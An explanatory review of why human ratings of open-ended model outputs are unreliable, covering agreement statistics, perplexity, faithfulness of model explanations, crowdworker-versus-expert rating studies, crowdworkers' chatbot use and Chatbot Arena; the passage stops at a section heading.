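# Why human ratings of open-ended model outputs are unreliable, and what metrics for free-form explanations must capture

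## Ratings, codes, explanations and what it means to measure them well

Open-ended output is text for which many answers are acceptable, such as a short story, a chatbot's reply, a summary, a label for a theme in an interview, or an explanation of why a model answered as it did. Because such text cannot be checked against a single correct answer, researchers have mostly judged its quality by asking people to rate it or by computing an automatic score.

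Judging open-ended text reliably was a problem before chatbots existed. Social scientists have sorted newspapers, speeches and interviews by hand for decades, a practice called content analysis, and much of the vocabulary for judging open-ended text comes from them. Language models are programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict the next word, and they can write by doing so repeatedly. They have made the problem more pressing because they produce a great deal of open-ended text and researchers now also use them to grade it. A model used as a grader is called an LLM (large language model) judge.

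### One passage and three outputs

Suppose a researcher who studies rural transport records this remark in an interview:

> They cut the night bus in March. My sister drives me to work now, but I don't like asking her.

One possible summary is "Since the night bus ended, the speaker has relied on a sister for lifts to work," which keeps the arrangement. Another is "The speaker feels uneasy about needing lifts now that the night bus has gone," which keeps the feeling. A reader with room for only one sentence could accept either, but not "The speaker's sister refuses to drive," which is false.

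The researcher may also want a code, a short label for what the passage is about. Labelling text this way is called coding. The remark could be coded as "loss of public services", "dependence on family" or "reluctance to ask for help", and the most useful code depends on the subject of the study. In open coding, the researcher invents codes while reading, with no list fixed in advance. Researchers can also work from a codebook, which is a list of codes with rules for applying them.

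Suppose a language model receives the passage with the question "Is the speaker content with the journey to work?" and answers "no". One explanation is that the model relied on the words "I don't like asking her". Another is that the word "cut" made a negative reply more likely. Some computation inside the model produced the "no", and one or both explanations may misdescribe it. Rereading the passage will not settle which explanations are true, because it doesn't show that computation. There is also more than one right explanation, since a true one can be coarse or detailed, and can refer to words in the passage or to numbers inside the model.

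### Scores, choices and labels

Human raters usually score an output on a scale, choose between two outputs, or assign a label. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) used both scores and choices. Three annotators read the same 100 pieces of writing, in 50 matched pairs, and scored each piece from 1 to 5 on five aspects of quality. They did not know which model or condition had produced a piece, or what the other annotators thought. In a separate study of 30 pairs, an annotator saw two pieces in random order and marked a preference on a five-step scale, once for how well the writing followed its constraints and once for its overall quality.

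Three people scored every piece in the scoring study, so the researchers could check how closely the scores agreed. The preference study had only one annotator per pair, so we can't tell from it whether a second reader would have made the same choice.

According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), raters often agree more when they choose between two responses than when they score them, because comparing two responses is mentally easier than placing one on an absolute scale. A rater who would hesitate between a 3 and a 4 for the first summary of the bus passage may have no trouble preferring it to the second. However, a preference between two outputs does not show whether both are good or both are poor.

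Labels ask the rater to put a text into a category, and most of the effort goes into defining that category. In the framework of *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), every codebook entry has a label, a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and an example. It also specifies whether the values are plain categories or ordered levels. For "dependence on family", an exclusion rule might tell the coder to leave out help that the speaker could easily do without. Without that rule, two coders may disagree about the sister's lifts only because they have different rules in mind.

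Many studies do not write down their rules. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 50 measurement tasks that researchers publishing in eight leading social science journals had given to language models. In 29 of them, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was "offensive" but did not define the word.

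### Raters who agree and are wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement captures what the researcher means to capture. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) connects the two through the steps a researcher takes to develop a code. The researcher starts with a broad concept such as "democracy", chooses a specific formulation of it for one study, and then writes rules for finding it in text. The rules are valid if they track that formulation, and reliable if different people can reproduce the results.

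Suppose two raters read twenty interviews for a study of which speakers feel comfortable relying on their families. Both mark "yes" whenever a relative gives practical help, and they agree on all twenty interviews. One speaker does not like asking a sister for lifts, so the correct label under the study's definition is "no", but both raters mark "yes". Their reliability is perfect, and no calculation on their labels alone could reveal the mistake. Finding it requires outside evidence, such as the speaker's answer to a follow-up question.

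Outside checks of that kind are rare for open-ended text, but *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) discusses one. Matz and colleagues had human raters and ChatGPT score transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. The researchers knew independently whether each couple had exchanged contact details. The human and model scores correlated more strongly with each other (between 0.21 and 0.35, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one) than with the actual outcome (about 0.12 for both). Both the raters and the model treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, but in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. The agreement between them was modest, and Pita notes that this was a single study, of prediction rather than coding.

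Errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones because they can create a difference between groups where none exists, while random errors tend to blur the comparison. Pita also reports a study in which Ashwin and colleagues had language models apply nineteen codes to 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the codes, the best model's errors varied with characteristics of the people interviewed. For the low educational ambition code, this bias was strong enough to reverse the sign of a relationship, so an analyst would have reported a finding that is not in the interviews. A conventional classifier that the team trained on the same codes had biased errors on only one of the nineteen, so the difficulty of the task is unlikely to explain the language model's bias.

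Disagreement is also ambiguous evidence, because careful coders can disagree without either misreading the text. One may decide that the bus passage shows family support because the sister does drive, while another may decide that it does not because the speaker hates to ask. Nakamura and colleagues treat some of this disagreement as unavoidable and point out a trade-off. A rule such as "count the word *sister*" would give identical results whoever applied it, but it would capture little of what the researcher cares about. A holistic judgement comes closer to the concept but leaves more to each reader's interpretation.

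Human ratings nevertheless remain the usual standard for everything else. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* summarises typical correlations with human labels on open-ended tasks as roughly 0.70 to 0.85 for LLM judges and 0.40 to 0.60 for BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is to a reference text. Human evaluation scores 1.0 only because it is the baseline, so the comparison cannot detect errors in the human labels. In the journals that Desai and colleagues studied, by far the most common way to validate a model's output was to compare it with an accepted set of labels, usually human ones. Researchers reported no validation for eight of the 50 tasks.

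### Agreement beyond chance: Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of texts on which two raters agree. It has a well-known flaw. If almost every text deserves a "no", two raters who answer "no" out of habit will agree almost all the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

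α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the raters actually show and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance, and not the texts, determined who gave which label. Perfect agreement makes Dₒ zero and alpha 1. When the raters disagree exactly as often as chance would produce, alpha is 0.

For two raters who answer yes or no about every text, the formula reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) · o₀₁ / (n₀ · n₁)

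Here n is the total number of labels, n₀ the number of "no" labels, n₁ the number of "yes" labels, and o₀₁ the number of texts on which the raters disagreed. With 20 texts and two raters, n is 40.

Suppose the code is rare. The raters agree on "no" for 18 texts and split on the other two. Each split adds one "yes" and one "no", so there are 38 "no" labels and two "yes" labels, and

α = 1 − (39 × 2) / (38 × 2) = 1 − 78/76 ≈ −0.03

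Now suppose that the code is common. The raters agree on "yes" for nine texts and on "no" for nine, and again split on two. There are 20 labels of each kind, and

α = 1 − (39 × 2) / (20 × 20) = 1 − 78/400 ≈ 0.81

| | Rare code | Common code |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters "no" | 18 | 9 |
| Both raters "yes" | 0 | 9 |
| Raters split | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.3% | 48.7% |
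| Alpha | −0.03 | 0.81 |

The percentages are identical, but the raters of the rare code never agreed on a "yes". If the study is meant to find passages that deserve a "yes", there is no evidence in these labels that the two raters recognise the same thing. The slightly negative value is not alarming in itself, since it can easily fall a little below zero in a sample this small.

The raters were not necessarily careless. If none of the 20 texts truly deserved a "yes", each rater could have made one mistake and been right 95% of the time. Alpha near zero shows that the labels do not separate one text from another, which may be because the sample contains too few cases of a rare code. Alpha is also unstable in such samples. If the raters had agreed on "yes" for just one of the 18 texts, their agreement would still be 90%, but alpha would rise to 0.46. A sample with more true cases of the code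 gives a steadier estimate.

Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing ratings and with rating scales. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, so the researcher picks a function that weights each difference. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when he treats the values as unrelated categories, 0.815 when he treats them as ranks and 0.849 when he treats them as evenly spaced numbers. A reported alpha therefore means little unless the author also states which function was used.

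Many authors report no such figure. Desai and colleagues found that researchers most often compared a model's labels with a standard using percentage agreement or correlation, either of which can make reliability look better than it is. When researchers compute alpha for real coding tasks, it is often low, even among attentive readers.

### Held-out likelihood and perplexity

Automatic scores avoid the trouble of recruiting raters. One of the oldest tests how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The probability that the model gives to this text is the held-out likelihood. For a passage of k words, a language model builds it up one word at a time:

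P(w₁ … wₖ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a word given the words before it. Long passages have tiny probabilities, so researchers usually take the logarithm, or convert the figure into perplexity:

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₖ)^(−1/k)

If a model gives "my" a probability of 1/8, "sister" after "my" a probability of 1/4, and "drives" after "my sister" a probability of 1/2, the likelihood of "my sister drives" is 1/8 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. A model that gave the three words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 would have a likelihood of 1/16 and a perplexity of about 2.5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but the comparison is fair only if both models are tested on the same text and divide it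 into words in the same way.

These quantities need no raters and are highly reliable, because anyone with the model and the text can reproduce them. Their validity depends on the use. They are close to ideal for measuring prediction, but neither formula measures whether a summary is accurate, a code is apt or an explanation is true. A researcher who uses them to judge these qualities assumes that the qualities improve as prediction does.

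Researchers long made that assumption about topic models, which are statistical models that find groups of co-occurring words in a collection of documents and represent each document as a mixture of those groups. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) tested the assumption with human readers and found that models with better likelihood can have less meaningful topics.

### Semantic validity

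Likelihood does not capture what content analysts call semantic validity, Krippendorff's term for the degree to which categories match what the texts mean in the context of the study. Context matters because "Loss of public services" may be a good category for the bus passage in a study of local government but a useless one in a study of how siblings get along.

Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010), in *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, applied semantic validity to a topic model of legislative speeches, which estimated the topics and their keywords from the speeches themselves. With a hand-written codebook, researchers define each category before applying it to the texts. With the topic model, they had to work out afterwards whether the groups of words it produced meant anything. For Quinn and his co-authors, semantic validity therefore requires that each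 category have a coherent meaning and that the categories relate to one another in a way that makes sense. For example, a topic about taxes should be closer to one about budgets than to one about abortion.

A narrower version, due to DiMaggio and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell apart different meanings of the same word. In the bus passage, "cut" refers to a service that ended, but in another interview it might refer to an injury. A category that groups the two meanings because they share a word fails this test, however well it predicts where "cut" will appear.

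No standard way to check any of this has emerged. In *Beyond standardization*, Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025) reviewed 789 studies that used topic models and found that the studies had not converged on particular validation methods. The reviewers suspect this is partly because a topic model has no correct set of topics to compare against, since researchers run one to discover categories that nobody had written down.

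### Plausibility and faithfulness

A reader can check a summary or a code against the original passage, but an explanation of a model's answer describes something the reader cannot see, so its quality has two parts. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's decision.

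Either can occur without the other. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce the kind of reason a person would give. "The speaker doesn't like asking her sister" is such a reason, and it would sound just as good if the model had in fact reacted to the word "cut". Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, since it encourages the judge to trust it without good reason.

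They conclude that people's judgements of how good an explanation is should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. A person who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Anyone else can only report whether it sounds right. The same objection applies to marking explanations against reasons that people wrote in advance, because those reasons record how a person would have decided.

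An explanation can help people do their work without accurately describing what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". When the model is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would show what the model had relied on.

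An explanation can still be tested against the model's behaviour, but each such test relies on an assumption. In an erasure test, the researcher deletes the words that the explanation names and sees whether the answer changes. For the bus passage, that means removing "but I don't like asking her" and asking the question again. If the answer is still "no", the explanation looks unfaithful. But the word "cut" might be enough to produce a "no" by itself, so the test could miss a contribution from the deleted words. Erasure is reliable only if different parts of the input contribute independently to the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption in this line of work but do not endorse it. Other tests assume that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs whenever it gives similar answers, or that two models with the same answers must have reached them in the same way, and both assumptions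 can be false.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will pass such tests everywhere. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it must leave something out, and a determined critic will always find an input where the omission shows. They would rather measure the degree of faithfulness, which could establish that a method is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Researchers have since produced many tests but have not agreed on a measure. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers can observe it only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it, so conclusions about an explanation's faithfulness can change from one task or model to the next.

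## Crowdworkers and trained readers judging the same texts

Many published ratings of open-ended text come from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers can check these ratings without an answer key by having people who judge writing or conversation professionally rate the same texts, then comparing the scores.

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compares crowdworkers' and trained readers' judgments of the same short stories. It begins with a survey of 45 papers, published from 2018 to 2020 at three leading conferences on language processing, that used Mechanical Turk workers to judge English text such as stories, metaphors and puns. Thirty-five of the papers omit the workers' pay, 32 omit the qualifications required, and 14 omit the number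 of raters. Only 11 mention limiting the task to English-speaking countries or testing the workers' English. The most common format was a five-point scale, but 19 of the 24 papers with such a scale labeled only its two ends, so each worker had to decide what a 3 meant.

### Human and GPT-2 stories on one scale

The researchers then reproduced the most common study design from these papers. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum where people write short fiction on request. For each prompt, they had a story by a Reddit user and stories by GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model they had trained further on the forum's stories. They cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability, with a one-sentence question defining each quality. Workers earned $0.20 per story.

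Each worker took part in only one experiment. One group saw only GPT-2 stories, three groups saw only human stories, each on a different day, and a fifth group saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt together. All the workers were in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. Many of the GPT-2 stories strayed from the prompt very quickly, so a careful reader should have scored them lower.

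| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories alone, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories alone, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories alone, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, human stories beside GPT-2's | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
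| Workers, GPT-2 stories beside human ones | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Workers who saw only human-written stories or only GPT-2 stories gave the two kinds similar scores. GPT-2's stories scored significantly worse on coherence and relevance against the day 1 scores for human-written stories, on relevance and likability against the day 2 scores, and only on coherence against the day 3 scores. The same study would have reported different weaknesses depending on the day it was run.

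A poor choice of workers could have reversed the result. When Karpinska and colleagues admitted only workers from countries where English is not the main language, the human stories averaged 3.45 for coherence and 3.25 for relevance, both lower than the English-speaking group's scores for GPT-2.

Some workers went too fast to have read the stories properly. Mechanical Turk's log overstates working time because people accept several tasks at once and do them one after another, so the researchers measured the gap between a worker's consecutive submissions instead. One worker with a logged average of 360 seconds per story had a true median of 13 seconds, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher needed. Across the experiments, an average of 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds.

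Workers who saw both stories together rated the human one clearly higher on everything except grammar, where the teachers also found GPT-2 as good as the human writers. Most of the new gap came from lower scores for GPT-2, whose relevance score, for example, dropped from 3.44 to 2.70. The researchers suspect that raters become more generous when they read one incoherent story after another, and that a human story on the same page gives them a standard for comparison.

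### What the teachers did differently

The three English teachers came from the researchers' networks. For $125 each, they scored the 200 human stories and, a week later, 200 GPT-2 stories, using the same form as the workers. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set. They scored the GPT-2 stories 0.65 points lower than the human ones on coherence, 1.28 lower on relevance and 0.73 lower on likability. Three other certified teachers, hired through the freelance site Upwork, also scored GPT-2 lower on all three and about the same on grammar.

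The design does not isolate the effect of the teachers' training. The same three teachers scored both kinds of story, so they could carry a standard over from one set to the next, whereas the workers who scored only GPT-2's stories had never seen the human ones. In interviews, the teachers said they had needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale and had to adjust it again for GPT-2's stories. Most workers rated only one or two stories in total.

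The teachers found coherence easy to score in human stories but the hardest quality to score in GPT-2's, because they kept looking for an author's intention behind the strange turns. They spent an average of 70 seconds on each human story and 87 on each GPT-2 story. The crowdworkers' average fell from 135 seconds to 92, so they spent less time on the harder texts. Their averages include some waiting between tasks, so the direction of the change is more informative than the times themselves. The teachers suggested showing human and GPT-2 stories together and writing a standard rubric for the scores.

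### Guessing who wrote a text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked raters whether a person or a machine wrote a passage, a question that has a correct answer. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five stories, local news articles or recipes. Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2. They were right 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, its much larger successor, about as often as random guessing would be. About two thirds of their answers in the GPT-3 experiments were "human", although the model wrote half of the passages.

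The workers may have guessed at chance because GPT-3's passages contained few signs of machine authorship, so their accuracy alone does not prove that they were careless. In a sample of 150 comments explaining their judgments, 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling or tone, and 25% concerned content. Some workers took features such as spelling mistakes as signs of a human author, while others took the same features as signs of a machine. One worker attributed a GPT-3 story to a human because they thought a machine would not understand a pirate's wish to be at home with his wife and son.

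The team then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers, using the same GPT-3 passages:

- Written instructions told workers to watch for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Accuracy was 52%.
- Three practice passages, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation, brought accuracy to 55%.
- The same practice passages, each paired with a text from the opposite source, brought it to 53%.

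Only the single practice passages significantly improved accuracy overall, and the improvement was not significant within stories, news or recipes taken separately. The passages also changed what workers looked at, as the share of comments about content doubled to 50%. They made workers more confident too. About 65% of answers were "definitely" one or the other, up from about 50%, a much larger rise than the one in accuracy.

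Both studies are dated, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 were far weaker writers than current models. Karpinska and colleagues could check their raters only because they could safely assume that the human stories were better. That assumption no longer holds, so more recent researchers have had to check crowdworkers in other ways, such as comparing them with experts question by question or planting an obvious error.

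### Empathic replies and hotel summaries

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, took the question-by-question approach. They used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal difficulty and another responds. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions about empathy. The 21 questions covered, for example, how far the reply validated the person's emotions or offered unsolicited advice. Three communication specialists answered them, and the team compared their answers with crowdworkers' ratings.

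Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, as alpha does, and penalises larger differences between scores more heavily. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.33 between crowd and experts and 0.58 between one expert and another. The crowd's average score was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions, and they suspect that crowdworkers gave people credit for meaning well.

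In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Of four crowdworkers, one called it dismissive, one thought it validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, and one thought it demonstrated understanding.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, agreed with the experts at a median kappa of 0.60. Comparing this with the crowd's result is not quite fair, because the model's instructions included a description of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores, while most of the crowdworkers received much less guidance.

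Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, gave crowdworkers a more factual task. They recruited 124 native English speakers through Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. The workers read hotel descriptions alongside short promotional summaries written by a language model, and marked anything in a summary that the description contradicted, did not mention or presented differently. Two of each worker's ten items were attention checks with a planted error, such as views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

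Only 24% of the workers passed. The marking was also poor. Specialists at the hotel search company trivago reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no actual error in 32. Wrong markings were more common in longer descriptions, so the researchers think that workers marked a statement as wrong when they could not quickly find the sentence that supported it. An older set of ratings for the same kind of summary was more reliable. Those workers only had to label a whole summary as faulty or not, and 19 to 22 of the 30 judgements on each summary came from people who had passed an attention check.

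### Workers who answer with a chatbot

Since the release of ChatGPT, workers have also been able to hand the task to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's style. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a share of about a third among 168 workers on Prolific about a month later. Both teams deliberately chose a writing task that is laborious for people and easy for a model, so the figures do not carry over to ratings.

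The newest estimate is far lower and covers a much wider range of work. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. About half of the affected submissions included help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer.

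The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose records the team did not have. It could also be lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) describes a June 2026 survey of German participants on Prolific, in which 6% said they used AI to write or select answers. The 6% is a share of people, not submissions, so it is compatible with the 1%.

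Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They looked for copy-and-paste patterns and admissions of AI use, and suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. They could not confirm individual cases, but detection errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

Researchers often have to guess whether crowdworkers used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, and 44 of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-written answers. Of those 44, 28 had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's study, by contrast, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not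 statistically significant.

Workers' use of chatbots cannot fully explain poor ratings. Both 2021 studies predate ChatGPT, as do two of the four collections that Kumar and colleagues used. In the hotel study, two of the three language models that the team tried as judges passed the attention check that most workers failed, so workers who had pasted the task into one of those models would probably have done better.

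### Effort, skill, scales and definitions

A bad rating can come from low effort, lack of skill, an uncalibrated scale or an undefined criterion. These causes call for different remedies, and the studies can partly separate them.

Low effort accounts for some of the gap between workers and teachers. When Karpinska and colleagues excluded day 2 ratings from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, the coherence score for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Grammar rose only to 4.04, well below the teachers' 4.50, and relevance and likability barely changed.

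The effect of skill is harder to isolate. After Clark and colleagues rejected 445 people across their experiments for copied, vague or irrelevant explanations, the untrained workers who remained still did no better than chance. These workers had made some effort, but many were looking for bad grammar in text that had little of it. In the empathy study, crowdworkers may have lacked the training to see why a well-meant remark was dismissive, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have tried less hard than the experts.

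The side-by-side experiment is the best evidence that crowdworkers' rating scales are uncalibrated. Workers with the same qualifications, on the same platform, recognised GPT-2's stories as worse once they had a human story as a reference point. Some of the gap between crowd and expert ratings of empathy may have the same cause. If a crowd scores every reply one point too high, its weighted kappa with the experts falls, even if it ranks the replies exactly as they do. But a shifted scale would not lead one person to call a remark validating and another to call it dismissive.

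Experts also disagree when criteria are undefined. The three experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (kappas from 0.69 to 0.81) but much less on whether its language was fluent (0.11 to 0.41). Gemini tended to agree more with the experts on questions where the experts agreed more with one another (a correlation of 0.67). For crowdworkers, that correlation was only 0.17. Vague questions thus seem to explain much of the variation in how well Gemini matched the experts, but crowdworkers often matched them poorly even on clear questions.

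### Screening, pay, training and side-by-side display

Researchers usually screen workers by their record. Karpinska and colleagues tightened their entry requirements in steps and found that minimum approval rates and numbers of completed tasks made little difference to agreement. Restricting the task to workers in English-speaking countries seemed to help, as alpha for grammar rose from 0.05 to 0.21, but alpha was −0.03 when they repeated the task on another day with the same requirements.

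Approval rates are a poor measure of worker quality because few researchers ever reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have an approval rate of 98% or more. Researchers on Prolific seem to be no stricter. They approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly banned AI and the researcher had decided whether to pay.

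Screening by behaviour is more promising, but it discards many ratings. Removing everyone with a median time under 40 seconds would have eliminated about two fifths of the ratings Karpinska and colleagues collected. Comprehension questions still catch some people. Current chatbots could answer one used in Xu and Malkin's survey, yet only 67.4% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that the suspected users used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

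Researchers have also tried to discourage chatbot use, with mixed results. In a second experiment on Prolific, with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues asked some of them directly not to use a language model and showed them the text as an image, which is harder to copy. Estimated use fell from 27.6% to 15.9%. However, among summaries that appeared to be human-written, those from workers who had been asked directly contained fewer of the essential keywords. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting. Suspected AI use was much lower than without the block, though still at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

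There is little evidence that better pay improves ratings. Schmidtová and colleagues paid £8 an hour and added £4.60 for workers who passed the attention checks, which brought the total above Prolific's recommended £9. Three quarters of the workers still failed the checks. Because every worker had the same offer, the study cannot show whether the bonus helped. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was more common in better-paid submissions, though this is only a correlation. Spending the money on different raters may help more. For 200 stories, Karpinska and colleagues spent about $144 on Mechanical Turk workers, $187.50 on the teachers from their networks and $262.50 on the teachers from Upwork.

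Training workers on more than the three practice passages has not closed the gap either. For one collection in the empathy study, eight workers received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 annotations. When they judged whether a reply explored the other person's feelings, a fairly concrete question, their kappa with the experts was 0.51, while the experts' kappas with one another ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. Clark and colleagues still recommend practice examples, because the examples direct attention to content, and suggest that extended training for a stable group of workers may help more.

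Showing the texts side by side has the clearest effect of all these remedies, but only on average ratings. When workers saw both stories, their agreement on coherence (alpha) was 0.07 for the human stories and 0.04 for GPT-2's, no better than before. As a group they could tell which source wrote better stories, but they still did not agree on which individual stories were good. The method also requires a reference text good enough to serve as the standard, and choosing between two answers introduces other biases, such as a preference for confident answers.

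The obvious remedy for undefined criteria is the rubric that the teachers asked for, or a full codebook, which crowdworkers can also apply. Neither of the 2021 teams tested either remedy.

### How far experts agree

On average, experts separate good text from bad more clearly than crowdworkers do, but they often disagree with each other about a single text. In the story study, the alphas for each group of three raters were as follows:

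| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Teachers, human stories | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Upwork teachers, human stories | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories alone | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.54 | −0.07 |
| Upwork teachers, GPT-2 stories | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

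On human stories, the teachers from the researchers' networks had no higher alpha than the workers on day 1. Part of the reason is that alpha corrects for chance agreement. All three teachers gave the same grammar score to 35.5% of the human stories, compared with 15.5% for the three workers. But the teachers' grammar scores were mostly high, so much of their agreement could have arisen by chance, as with the rare code in the earlier example. The relevance of GPT-2's stories varied a great deal, and the same teachers reached an alpha of 0.54 when rating it. No group agreed much beyond chance on likability, which is unsurprising because likability is a matter of taste.

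Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 cases in which their scores had differed most, excluding likability. In about a fifth of the cases, they agreed as soon as they rescored the story, so the original difference had been a lapse. By the end, they agreed on 80%. Some disputes arose because one teacher lacked background knowledge that the story relied on. Another arose because the definition of "grammar" did not cover slang that broke grammatical rules but suited the prompt. The remaining differences were due to how strict each teacher was. Consensus reached through discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement, since one teacher may have persuaded the other.

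The experts in the empathy study agreed with one another more, but they were three of the paper's own authors, and one of them had trained with another. The people who had received the replies also rated them on six of the questions. On these six, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both scored generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even without any shared insight. Still, several of these questions asked how far a reply would make its recipient feel understood, accepted or cared for, and the recipient is better placed than a communication expert to judge that.

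## Votes between two chatbot answers

Someone who asks a question is well placed to judge whether the answer helped. Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, collects such judgements on a very large scale. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed language models side by side, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

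In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose votes over scores because it is hard to get so many people to apply one grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models. Unlike the crowdworkers who rated stories and empathic replies, these users are unpaid and ask their own questions. But they are not a cross-section of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected most to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models.

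### From votes to ratings

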